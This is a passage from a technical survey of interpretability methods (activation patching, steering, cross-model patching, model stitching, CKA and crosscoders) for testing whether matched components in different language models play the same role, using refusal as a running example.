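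By this standard, both directions that Makelov and colleagues learned are inflated, because patching them has a larger effect than patching the whole activation (46.7 per cent against −8, and 140.7 against 123.6). An excess shows only that the network doesn't produce the extra effect by itself, so the direction may still be useful. The comparison can also miss a misleading direction. The one in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation and would pass. An auditor who learns a direction in each of two models should therefore report the whole-activation patch and, for MLP neurons, the effect without the direction's nullspace part. Otherwise, matching effects might only show that the same training objective succeeded in both models.

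### Steering beyond the normal range

Adding a large multiple of a direction can push activations to values that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a unit or direction a *hidden pathway* if it is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but affects behaviour under an intervention. Leaving the natural range can be harmless, but if a hidden pathway produces the effect, the experiment misrepresents how the model normally works.

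Damage to the text can also distort the score. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered models towards refusal and detected refusals by keywords. They discarded outputs with fewer than five tokens, with a token repeated more than 15 times in a row, or with very low probability under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this removed about 24 per cent of the outputs. Their keyword classifier agreed with an independent judge on 78 per cent of outputs overall, but on only 50 per cent at the highest steering strength. A comparison using this classifier at that strength would be weak evidence of whether two components affect refusal in the same way.

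A safer approach is to steer each component at several strengths, starting with the amount it usually writes when it fires, and compare them only where the text remains coherent. Another is to steer along the activations that real inputs produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the model's activations and steers along it rather than in a straight line, which may leave the surface.

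### Predicting side effects before steering

Steering each latent in a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict which latents will steer cleanly. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two properties of 300 latents in each of four models. *Stability* is the absolute cosine between a latent's effect on the logits in one context and its mean effect, averaged over contexts. *Collateral* is the number of later latents that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the logits. Duan predicted both from statistics that need no steering, such as how closely other latents' decoder directions crowd the latent's own, how often it fires with other latents, and how large its logit weights are.

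Duan then ranked latents that the predictor hadn't seen and steered with the top and bottom groups in new contexts. The table gives the results for the main predictor in each model, with 25 to 32 latents per group.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
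| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The differences in stability were statistically significant only in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, while the differences in collateral were significant in every model except Pythia-70M. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2 Small, but the size of the logit weights predicted collateral best in Pythia-70M and Llama, and the length of the encoder direction predicted stability best in Gemma. An auditor would therefore have to refit the predictor for each model and dictionary. In the two larger models, even the latents predicted to be clean had a stability of only about 0.2, which agrees with Hoang and colleagues' finding that few latents have one consistent effect.

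Khan and colleagues tried to predict the smallest steering coefficient at which each latent raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents in crowded regions of the dictionary generally needed smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B and no stronger than −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the coefficient among latents that responded at all. Knowing how often latents fired together did little to improve the predictions. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a crowded latent also pushes along its neighbours' directions, which helps if the neighbours promote refusal too. They did not measure side effects, but Duan found more of them for crowded latents in GPT-2 Small, so latents that need smaller coefficients may also cause more side effects.

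The effect of adding a given vector depends only on the model, not on how crowded the vector's direction is in the dictionary. Training a larger dictionary could surround the same direction with new neighbours without changing the effect of adding it. Crowding can help an auditor decide which latents to test first and at what strengths, but two matched latents with equally crowded directions may still have different effects.

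## Testing across models with transplanted activations

When two matched components are in different models, the layers that read their outputs also differ, so even identical output vectors can have opposite effects. If ablating the components gives unequal results, the cause could be the components themselves or the later layers. An auditor can find out which by moving an activation from one model into the other, so that the same later layers process both components' outputs.

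### Patching an activation from one model into another

In cross-model patching, the auditor runs both models on the same input and records the component's activation in the source model. They then rerun the target model, replacing its activation at the same layer and token position with the recorded one. The target's later layers compute an output from the new value, and the auditor compares this output with those of both unpatched models.

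Suppose a component writes an amount u along some direction, and the later layers add u × r to the refusal logit. The table gives u × r for a base model, its fine-tuned version and the two hybrids.

| What fine-tuning changed | Base | Fine-tuned | Base with fine-tuned activation | Fine-tuned with base activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 3 × 2 = 6 | −3 × 2 = −6 | −6 | 6 |
| The readers | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × −2 = −6 | 6 | −6 |
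| Both | 3 × 2 = 6 | −3 × −2 = 6 | −6 | −6 |

If only the activation changed, the patch reproduces the whole difference between the models. If only the readers changed, the patch has no effect, even though the two models behave in opposite ways. A patch with no effect is therefore evidence that the target's readers respond the same way to both activations, but it doesn't show how the source's readers respond. In the last row, the two changes cancel, so the component plays the same role in both models. Yet each hybrid has an effect that neither model produces, so a failed transplant doesn't prove that the roles differ.

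*Test, then Route* (2026) scores a patch between two prompts by the share of the gap it closes. The same score works for two models. If LD is the difference between the logits of two answers, then

R = (LD of patched target − LD of target) / (LD of source − LD of target)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the target now gives the source's value. The score is unstable when the two models nearly agree, and it is undefined in the last row of the table. A patch can also make both answers unlikely, so *Test, then Route* counts a change of answer only if the two answers together have at least 30 per cent of the probability.

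A few controls take little extra work. Patching the target's own activation back in should change nothing; if the output changes, the code has an error. Ablating the target's component should change the output; if it doesn't, any replacement would look harmless. Patching in an unrelated component's activation, scaled to the same length, shows whether the target's output would stay the same with almost any activation at that point. The auditor should also patch in both directions, since activations from one model may work in the other even when the reverse fails.

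### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues introduced cross-model patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to find out why fine-tuning a language model on arithmetic had made it better at an unrelated task. In this task, each prompt places seven objects in labelled boxes and asks what one box contains. They identified a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that performs the task, then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama, replacing each remaining head's output with its average.

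| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The original circuit accounts for 88 to 97 per cent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. The circuits found directly in Goat and FLoat were larger, at 175 heads, and contained nearly all of the original circuit.

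Prakash and colleagues tested what the heads do by patching them within each model from prompts that changed only the object, the label or the position. The groups had the same functions in all four models. Some heads detect the position of the correct object, others transmit that position to the end of the prompt, and the "Value Fetchers" use it to retrieve the object's name.

They then ran Llama and a fine-tuned model on the same prompts and copied the outputs of each group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and copying the position transmitters' outputs gave a substantial part of the gain. The Value Fetcher result is weaker evidence of shared function, because these heads write the retrieved object almost directly into the prediction, so much of what is copied is the fine-tuned model's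 answer. The position transmitters are a better test, because Llama's own later heads have to use the copied position to find the object.

The researchers note that the activations were compatible even though fine-tuning could have moved the information into different directions. Their evidence covers one task and three fine-tuned versions of one model, and they patched only into the base model. They also tested heads in groups, so two heads within a group could have changed in opposite ways without affecting the group's total effect.

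### Later work on patching between checkpoints

Later studies patch whole layers. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps activations between a base model and a version trained on human preferences, one layer at a time, and measures how each swap changes the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response. *Representational Inertia* (2026) patches in the opposite direction from Prakash and colleagues. It puts the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at one layer and reports that this reverses fine-tuned behaviour.

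*Represented but misread* (2026) found a case much like the second row of the table above. It used prompts containing a textbook summary and moved activations between the base and fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2. The base model scored −0.12 on the study's output measure, and the fine-tuned model scored −0.50. Replacing activations at the summary's tokens didn't transfer this difference in either direction at any of the 12 layers tested, but replacing them at the tokens after the summary did. From layer 12, inserting the fine-tuned model's activations at those later tokens moved the base model's score to −0.50. The two checkpoints therefore represented the summary in interchangeable ways but processed it differently afterwards.

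The hybrids also overshot the fine-tuned models' scores. At layer 14, the base model reached −0.59 (R = 1.24). In a second model, Apertus, the fine-tuned activations took the base model to −0.48 at layer 12, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. An auditor who reported this as "more than full recovery" would be mistaking a mismatch between activations and readers for recovery.

A successful patch also doesn't locate the weights that fine-tuning changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that activation patching finds where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where it originates.

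### Fitting a map first

Because models trained from different seeds don't share coordinates, model stitching adds a translation step. The auditor cuts both networks at a chosen layer and keeps the front of one, the sender, and the back of the other, the receiver. They join the two with a simple map, usually

T(x) = Wx + b

and train only W and b, leaving both networks frozen. Then they test the hybrid on new inputs and compare it with the intact receiver.

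The training target for the map can be the correct labels, the receiver's own outputs, or the receiver's activations at the cut. The last option, direct matching, is the strictest because it penalises every difference in the activations, including those that don't affect the receiver's output.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) argues for stitching over scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. If X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and the average subtracted from each column, then

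CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if a rotation and a change of scale turn one set of activations into the other. It is also 1 if Y = −X, so it can't detect a reversal of every activation. In one of the paper's comparisons, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 while the error from stitching stayed within 5 per cent. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another for a task, whereas a low CKA shows only that they differ.

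A successful stitch in one direction does not establish equivalence. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) give the example of a layer that discards information. The layer maps its input perfectly to its output, but no map can fully recover the input from the output. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers and found that stitching often succeeded in only one direction, so they recommend fitting a map in each direction.

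### Stitching representations of different things

Stitching can succeed between representations that carry very different information, a more serious problem that success in both directions would not rule out. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* by training image classifiers on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. One classifier learned to use only the colour and another only the shape. On images where colour and shape both indicated the class, stitching the colour model into the shape model gave higher accuracy than the shape model had alone.

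Traces of the digit's shape might have passed through the colour model, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a receiver trained on greyscale digits, using only colour patches to fit and test the map. The receiver classified digits with 99 per cent accuracy. The hybrid sorted the colours into the receiver's ten classes with 100 per cent accuracy at every layer they tried.

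They even replaced the sender with random noise around ten fixed centres, one per class. The noise was also fully compatible with the digit classifier. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was about 4 per cent when the noise was stitched in before the second block of layers, 97 per cent before the third and 100 per cent after that.

Smith and colleagues favour the explanation that stitching needs little more than well-separated clusters. A map that can freely mix all the coordinates can send ten centres in general position to any ten points in the receiver's space. If each centre lands where the receiver represents the corresponding class, the hybrid classifies correctly, regardless of what distinguished the clusters in the sender. When they spread the noise out so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

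Another of their experiments is close to the problem of matched components with opposite effects. They stitched a digit classifier to itself, but trained the map with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 0 should produce the answer "1". This worked well, especially in later layers. A fitted map can likewise hide a reversed direction. Suppose component A adds a × d to the stream, where d has length one, and B adds −a × d. The reflection

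T(x) = x − 2(x · d)d

turns B's contribution into A's and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. The stitched model would then work perfectly, because the map had removed the difference the auditor was looking for. Between a base model and its fine-tuned version, which roughly share coordinates, an auditor should therefore patch without a map first.

In the colour-patch and noise experiments, unlike in ordinary stitching, the map is trained on a different task from the receiver's. These experiments show that a successful stitch is not enough to show shared information, but they don't show that most successful stitches are misleading. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because there may be no suitable map or training may not have found it.

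### Stricter stitching tests

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control, to measure how much the map learns by itself. If the random network does nearly as well as the trained one, the result gives little evidence about what the trained network learned. Another check is whether the method can find corresponding layers. *Model Stitching* had already reported high accuracy when stitching late layers into much earlier ones. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) finds that maps that perform well on the task can fail to identify layers in the same place in the architecture, and recommends direct matching as a compromise.

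Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, changed the images used to fit the map. For each training image, they started from random pixels and adjusted them until the sender's activations nearly matched those for the original. They then trained the map so that the hybrid would reproduce the receiver's own response to the adjusted image. If the two models rely on the same cues, the receiver responds to the adjusted image much as it did to the original. Otherwise, its response is essentially arbitrary, and the map can't learn anything useful from it.

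The hardest case tested was a sender that had learned to classify images by a planted coloured pixel. Ordinary stitching into a normal classifier gave high similarity scores in the deep layers, even with direct matching. With the adjusted images, similarity fell to chance. The correction doesn't work if the map is trained on the correct labels, because those labels don't depend on how the receiver responds.

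Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and text is harder to adjust gradually than pixels. Choosing where to cut the network is also more complicated in language models. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) fitted maps for 42 ordered pairs of language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each target layer corresponded to a band of source layers, and the maps were worse when only one source layer was allowed. A poor stitch between two single layers may therefore be due to which layers were paired.

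They also took a linear probe that detects false answers in the target model and applied it to the source model's mapped activations. It detected the source model's false answers with an average AUC of 0.66 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, so the mapped activations contain some information about whether an answer is false. This result doesn't show whether the source model uses that information, which is the question behind a dispute about whole representations.

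### The same function from different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied the question in networks simple enough to solve exactly. A two-layer linear network turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. If Q is any invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, because

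W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁

But the hidden activations become Qh. If H has one column of hidden activations per input, the table of similarities between inputs changes from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH, which can be quite different unless Q is a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues characterised all the weights that solve a given task. Many solutions allow almost any arrangement of hidden activations, and they give an example in which the activations trace the shape of an elephant.

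The second layer can also change while the first stays the same. Replacing W₂ with −W₂ negates every output without changing any hidden activation.

In their simulations, how well one network's hidden activations predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. They also reshaped the hidden activations of a nonlinear digit classifier into a picture of two elephants without changing its predictions on the training images.

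Such extreme solutions may be rare in practice. Braun and colleagues prove that networks whose output is least sensitive to noise in their *weights* must arrange their inputs in a way fixed by the training data. Neither robustness to noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data forces this arrangement. Ordinary training tends to favour small weights, which may explain why trained networks often resemble each other.

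### Fourteen language models with similar representations

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for the same separation in real language models. They compared 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They split each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. In a separate comparison, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so CKA needs its own baseline.

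Usama and Chang then tested whether the models share information about correctness. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9 per cent. To test whether the models use this information, they removed the directions each model's own probe relied on and counted how many answers changed.

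| Problems tested | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Solved by all 14 models (5 problems) | 1.5% |
| Solved by at least 10 of the 14 (60 to 100 problems for each of 8 models) | 5.5% (3 to 7% per model) |

The 1.5 per cent figure amounts to only about one changed answer, because five problems and 14 models give at most 70 answers. The 5.5 per cent figure is more reliable, but Usama and Chang don't report what happens when they remove random directions instead. That control can reverse the interpretation. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026), removing two directions of interest changed the margin between the top two answers by −0.014 in the one condition with a detectable effect, and removing two random directions changed it by −0.013.

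Correctness is also an unusual thing to test, because a model can answer a question without using any internal estimate of whether it will be right. Removing that estimate might therefore change little even if the models used most of their other shared information. The experiment supports only the claim that a probe could decode something about correctness that the models' answers hardly depended on.

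### Information that could be used and information that is used

Against this evidence, Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task Y if neither adds any information about Y once the other is known:

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input X in place of Y. If Z₂ adds nothing about the input once Z₁ is known, it can't add anything about a quantity computed from the input, and the same is true the other way round. So representations that are similar in this sense are functionally similar for every such task. A restricted version of the proof covers limited readers, such as linear ones, provided that each representation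 can be mapped to the other without loss.

In experiments with image classifiers, but not transformers, pairs of models with nearly perfect representational similarity almost always stitched well. Many pairs with low similarity also stitched well, because two models can keep the same information about a task while discarding different details of the input.

The theorem is compatible with Braun and colleagues' result because the two papers define function differently. Braun and colleagues define a network's function as the output it produces with its own readout weights, whereas Almudévar and Ortega's functional similarity concerns what a perfect readout could extract. The networks with readouts W₂ and −W₂ have identical hidden activations, so they are functionally similar by the second definition, even though they give opposite outputs.

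Components A and B from the refusal example satisfy the theorem's condition, since each one's activation determines the other's. A new readout fitted to either one could predict the same things, even though A raises the refusal logit and B lowers it. An auditor who wants to reuse a probe for dangerous requests can therefore rely on representational similarity, because the auditor supplies the readout. But to reuse a finding about what makes the model refuse, the auditor needs an experiment that runs the model's own later layers.

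## Reading crosscoder features that two models share

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two or more models at once. It doesn't need a separate step to match features across models, because each latent has one activation shared by the models and a separate decoder direction for each. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024, and it has become a standard tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. A crosscoder doesn't measure how either model uses a concept, but researchers usually infer this from the decoder directions. They conclude that both models use the concept alike if a latent's two directions are similar, and that fine-tuning changed its use if they diverge.

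### One activation and two directions

Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations xᴬ and xᴮ at the same token position. Each latent has an encoder direction for each model, and its activation depends on both:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + bᵢ)

The crosscoder then reconstructs the two activations from the same numbers f₁, f₂, …, using each model's own decoder directions:

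x̂ᴬ = cᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

x̂ᴮ = cᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

Training minimises the average over tokens of

|xᴬ − x̂ᴬ|² + |xᴮ − x̂ᴮ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|)

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Unlike in the autoencoder described earlier, decoder directions can have any length here, and researchers use the lengths to judge how much a latent belongs to each model.

The penalty adds the two lengths, which favours latents that belong to only one model. Suppose dᴬ has length 1, and giving dᴮ a length of 0.1 would slightly improve the reconstruction of model B. Doing so raises the sum of the lengths by 10 per cent. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors concatenated, √(1² + 0.1²), the increase would be only 0.5 per cent. Many recent crosscoders don't use the penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues,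 2025) recommends a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps the latents with the largest values of fᵢ(|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|) in each batch.

In every version, both reconstructions use the same activation fᵢ, so a latent's activations "in model A" and "in model B" always have a correlation of 1. Equal firing is therefore no evidence that both models compute the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons, by contrast, the correlations could have been low, so a high one was informative.

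### When one model supplies nearly all the activation

Suppose a latent has a bias of −1, and on some token eᴬ · xᴬ is 5.0 and eᴮ · xᴮ is 0.2. The activation is 5.0 + 0.2 − 1 = 4.2. Model A's term makes up 96 per cent of the positive input, and the latent would be inactive without that term, but the crosscoder still adds 4.2 × dᴮ to its reconstruction of model B.

The direction dᴮ does contain some evidence about B, since training has no reason to keep it unless it improves B's reconstruction. With the other latents held fixed and no sparsity penalty, the best choice is

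dᵢᴮ = E[fᵢ rᴮ] / E[fᵢ²]

where rᴮ is the part of B's activation that the rest of the crosscoder leaves unexplained. In other words, dᴮ is what tends to be present in B when the latent fires, even if A alone determines when that happens. Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 wherever A carries a concept. If B carries a corresponding vector v on 60 per cent of those tokens and nothing related on the others, then dᴮ = 0.6v. The latent looks shared, although B lacks the concept on four tokens in ten.

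Information may also leak from one model to the other through the reconstruction. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 48 crosscoders on Qwen2.5-3B and a version that had learned to call software tools through reinforcement learning. The base model never named a correct tool on the test prompts. When the crosscoder's reconstructions replaced its own activations, it did so on 6.8 per cent of prompts on average. Shportko and colleagues attribute this to tool-calling information in the shared decoder weights, but the information could also have come from the other model's activations.

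Comparing eᴬ · xᴬ with eᴮ · xᴮ is an unreliable way to check each model's contribution when the models are closely related, as Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. They studied student models before and after training in which a teacher model scores every token the student writes. This training changed a student's activations by only 7 to 12 per cent of their length. When the two inputs are so similar, moving weight from one encoder direction to the other hardly changes the latent's activation. Training the crosscoder therefore determines the sum eᴬ + eᴮ but leaves much of the difference at its random starting value.

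Their solution, the *swap readout*, puts one model's activation in both slots of the encoder and then does the same with the other model's:

fᵢ(A) = ReLU((eᵢᴬ + eᵢᴮ) · xᴬ + bᵢ)

fᵢ(B) = ReLU((eᵢᴬ + eᵢᴮ) · xᴮ + bᵢ)

Yu and colleagues gave their crosscoders a third slot for the teacher, which they held fixed, and rescaled the students' activations to the same average length. The table shows the two-model version applied to the latent above.

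| | eᴬ · xᴬ | eᴮ · xᴮ | eᴬ · xᴮ | eᴮ · xᴬ | Joint activation | A in both slots | B in both slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models carry the concept | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Only A carries it | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |

The first two columns and the joint activation are the same in both rows, so they can't show whether B carries the concept, but the swap readout can. When Yu and colleagues read the students through their own slots instead, the active latents overlapped with the swap readout's by only about a third.

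The swap readout also revealed differences in firing that a joint activation hides. In one student, a latent for the word "Wait" fired 35 per cent less often after training, even though its decoder directions before and after training were nearly the same. Such differences can affect behaviour. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues measured how some preliminary training had changed latents' activations, then added the decoded change to a student that hadn't had that training. The student's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 18.6 to 21.3 per cent, close to the 21.9 per cent of a student that had been given the training. Assigning the same changes to the wrong latents lowered accuracy to 15.9 per cent, although that drop was small enough to be due to chance.

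The swap readout works only if both models represent the concept in roughly the same direction. If eᴮ is the opposite of eᴬ, their sum is zero, and the readout gives the same result regardless of what the models represent. The readout is therefore least reliable for latents whose decoder directions differ between the models. For those, an auditor could fit a separate probe to each model's activations to predict when the latent fires, and test both probes on new text. The auditor could also train the dictionary to work with one model at a time. Ognev and colleagues do this by using one randomly chosen model to select the active latents in half of the training steps.

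### Relative norm and decoder cosine

Two numbers summarise a latent's pair of decoder directions. The first is the relative decoder norm, which Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, define as

R = |dᴬ| / (|dᴬ| + |dᴮ|)

A latent with a value near 1 contributes almost only to A's reconstruction, and one with a value near 0 contributes almost only to B's. At 0.5, both directions are equally long. Researchers call latents in a middle range *shared*.

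The formula and the range both vary. Minder and colleagues use

½ (1 + (|dᴬ| − |dᴮ|) / max(|dᴬ|, |dᴮ|))

and count latents between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. If dᴬ has length 2 and dᴮ has length 1, this formula gives 0.75, while R is 0.67. The latent is then outside Minder and colleagues' range but inside the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Lindsey and colleagues use in one analysis and call arbitrary. *ChronoLens* (2026), which applies crosscoders to language change, accepts a fourfold difference in length, equivalent to R between 0.2 and 0.8. In the example where B carries the concept on 60 per cent of the tokens, R is 1/1.6, or 0.625, if dᴬ has length 1.

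The second number is the cosine similarity of dᴬ and dᴮ. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual interpretation, which is that a cosine near 1 means both models use the feature similarly and a low or negative cosine means they use it differently.

Sometimes the crosscoder's design guarantees a cosine of 1. To make model-specific latents easier to interpret, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues force about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents to have identical directions in both models. For these latents, matching directions are therefore as uninformative about equivalence as equal firing.

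Cosines are also hard to interpret when the two models don't share coordinates. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token, with an ordinary dense one. The latents it designates as shared have cosines of about 1. The other latents in the shared range don't have high cosines, and a few are close to −1. Unrelated coordinate systems would explain cosines near zero, but not those near −1.

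### The first results on Claude and Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The latents' relative norms formed three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model and the rest shared.

Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues took this to suggest that these latents represent the same concept and perform the same function in both. For a few thousand, however, the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative. These are less than 1 per cent of the shared latents, but they may be about as numerous as the latents specific to either model. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but they described the work as preliminary and didn't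 test the idea.

An open replication trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B, using 400 million tokens. The vast majority of its shared latents were also closely aligned, though some again had very low or negative alignment. One shared latent fires at the end of acronyms in parentheses and raises the logit of the closing parenthesis in both models. Neither its shared activation nor its relative norm could have established that its direct effect on that token is similar in the two models.

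### Rotating features in a toy model

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated the low cosines in crosscoders for a base model and a fine-tuned one. The distribution of cosines for shared latents peaked near 1 and extended down to negative values. The latents with low cosines often fired only in specific contexts, and many responded to a single token.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then built a toy model that contains no neural network. It generates pairs of artificial activation vectors by adding up known features, some of which both "models" share. They rotated shared features to point in different directions in the two models, then trained a crosscoder on the resulting vectors. This reproduced a spread of cosines, and larger rotations shifted the spread toward lower values. They concluded that this supports interpreting low-cosine latents as "same features, used differently".

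The experiment shows that a crosscoder can detect a rotation when there is one. It provides no evidence about how a model uses the features, because the artificial activations don't feed into later layers and so don't affect any output.

### Four explanations for a low cosine

Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the explanation was *changed use*. For example, both models detect a request for dangerous instructions, but the fine-tuned model writes that information in a direction that makes it refuse.

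The second possibility is *rotation with unchanged use*. The fine-tuned model writes the concept in a new direction and its later layers read it from there, so the effect on the output is the same. A feature's direction can change similarly between layers of a single model. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, most latents' directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, even where the latent remained strong. In a crosscoder for the activations before and after one MLP layer, the two directions of a typical shared latent were only weakly correlated. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP layers pass on many features unchanged except for their direction.

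A third explanation is that the crosscoder has *merged two concepts* that occur together. When a response opens with "Sorry", the base model might represent the start of an apology and the fine-tuned model the start of a refusal. If the two rarely occur separately in the training text, one latent can cover both, with a different direction for each. Single-token latents seem especially prone to this, because a model represents many things about a token at once.

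The last is *poor fitting*. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length one, in both models, and the latent always has an activation of 1 when it fires. Each decoder direction is then an average over n firings. If the unexplained remainder of the activation has a typical length of σ and is independent across tokens and between the models, the expected cosine is roughly

1 / (1 + σ²/n)

With σ = 3, this is 0.99 after 900 firings but 0.5 after 9. In practice, a model and its fine-tuned version have similar remainders on the same text, which would keep the cosine higher. This noise pulls cosines towards zero, so it doesn't explain strongly negative ones.

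### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An auditor can compare these explanations by steering each model along its own decoder direction, on inputs where the latent fires, and recording the signed changes in the logits. The auditor can also retrain the crosscoder from another random seed, and test each model on its own with new text in which concepts that usually occur together appear separately.

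| Explanation | Steering each model along its own direction | Retraining with a new seed | New text, each model read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed use | Different effects | Similar directions | Both models represent the concept on the same inputs |
| Rotation, unchanged use | Same effects | Similar directions | Both models represent the concept on the same inputs |
| Two merged concepts | Probably different effects | Similar directions, or two separate latents | The models respond to different inputs |
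| Poor fitting | Weak or inconsistent effects | Different directions | No clear pattern |

When comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, the auditor can also add the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model's activations. If this still produces the base model's effect, later components still respond to that direction, even though the fine-tuned model now writes the concept along a different one.

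The usual way to ablate a shared feature in model B is to subtract fᵢdᵢᴮ from B's activation, but fᵢ may come almost entirely from model A's activation. On a token where B doesn't represent the concept, the subtraction pushes B's activation in the direction opposite to dᵢᴮ, because there is nothing to remove. Before ablating, the auditor should therefore establish where the concept is present in each model separately.

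The auditor can measure poor fitting directly by training a control crosscoder. *ChronoLens* trains a "null crosscoder" with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure as the real one. In model diffing, a control could use the base model in both slots, with separate random starting weights. The two sets of activations would be identical, so any low cosines would come from the fitting.

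### The nearest existing tests

No published study appears to have ablated or steered low-cosine shared latents in both models. Interventions have mostly targeted latents that belong to one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for instance, steers and ablates the top three non-shared latents for each of ten fine-tuned models. Minder and colleagues say they left shared latents relatively unexplored.

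Jiralerspong and Bricken used shared latents to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They steered one model along a latent's decoder direction and the other along the same direction after applying a fitted linear map, and a language model rated how similar the resulting texts were. They didn't test the second model's own decoder direction or break the ratings down by cosine.

Another of their experiments did use both sets of directions. They took a steering vector that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it, and averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighting each by the cosine similarity between its Llama direction and the steering vector. Steering Qwen with this average produced very similar sycophancy. The two models don't share coordinates, so this is an example of differently oriented directions having a similar effect, though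 for a group of latents rather than a single one.

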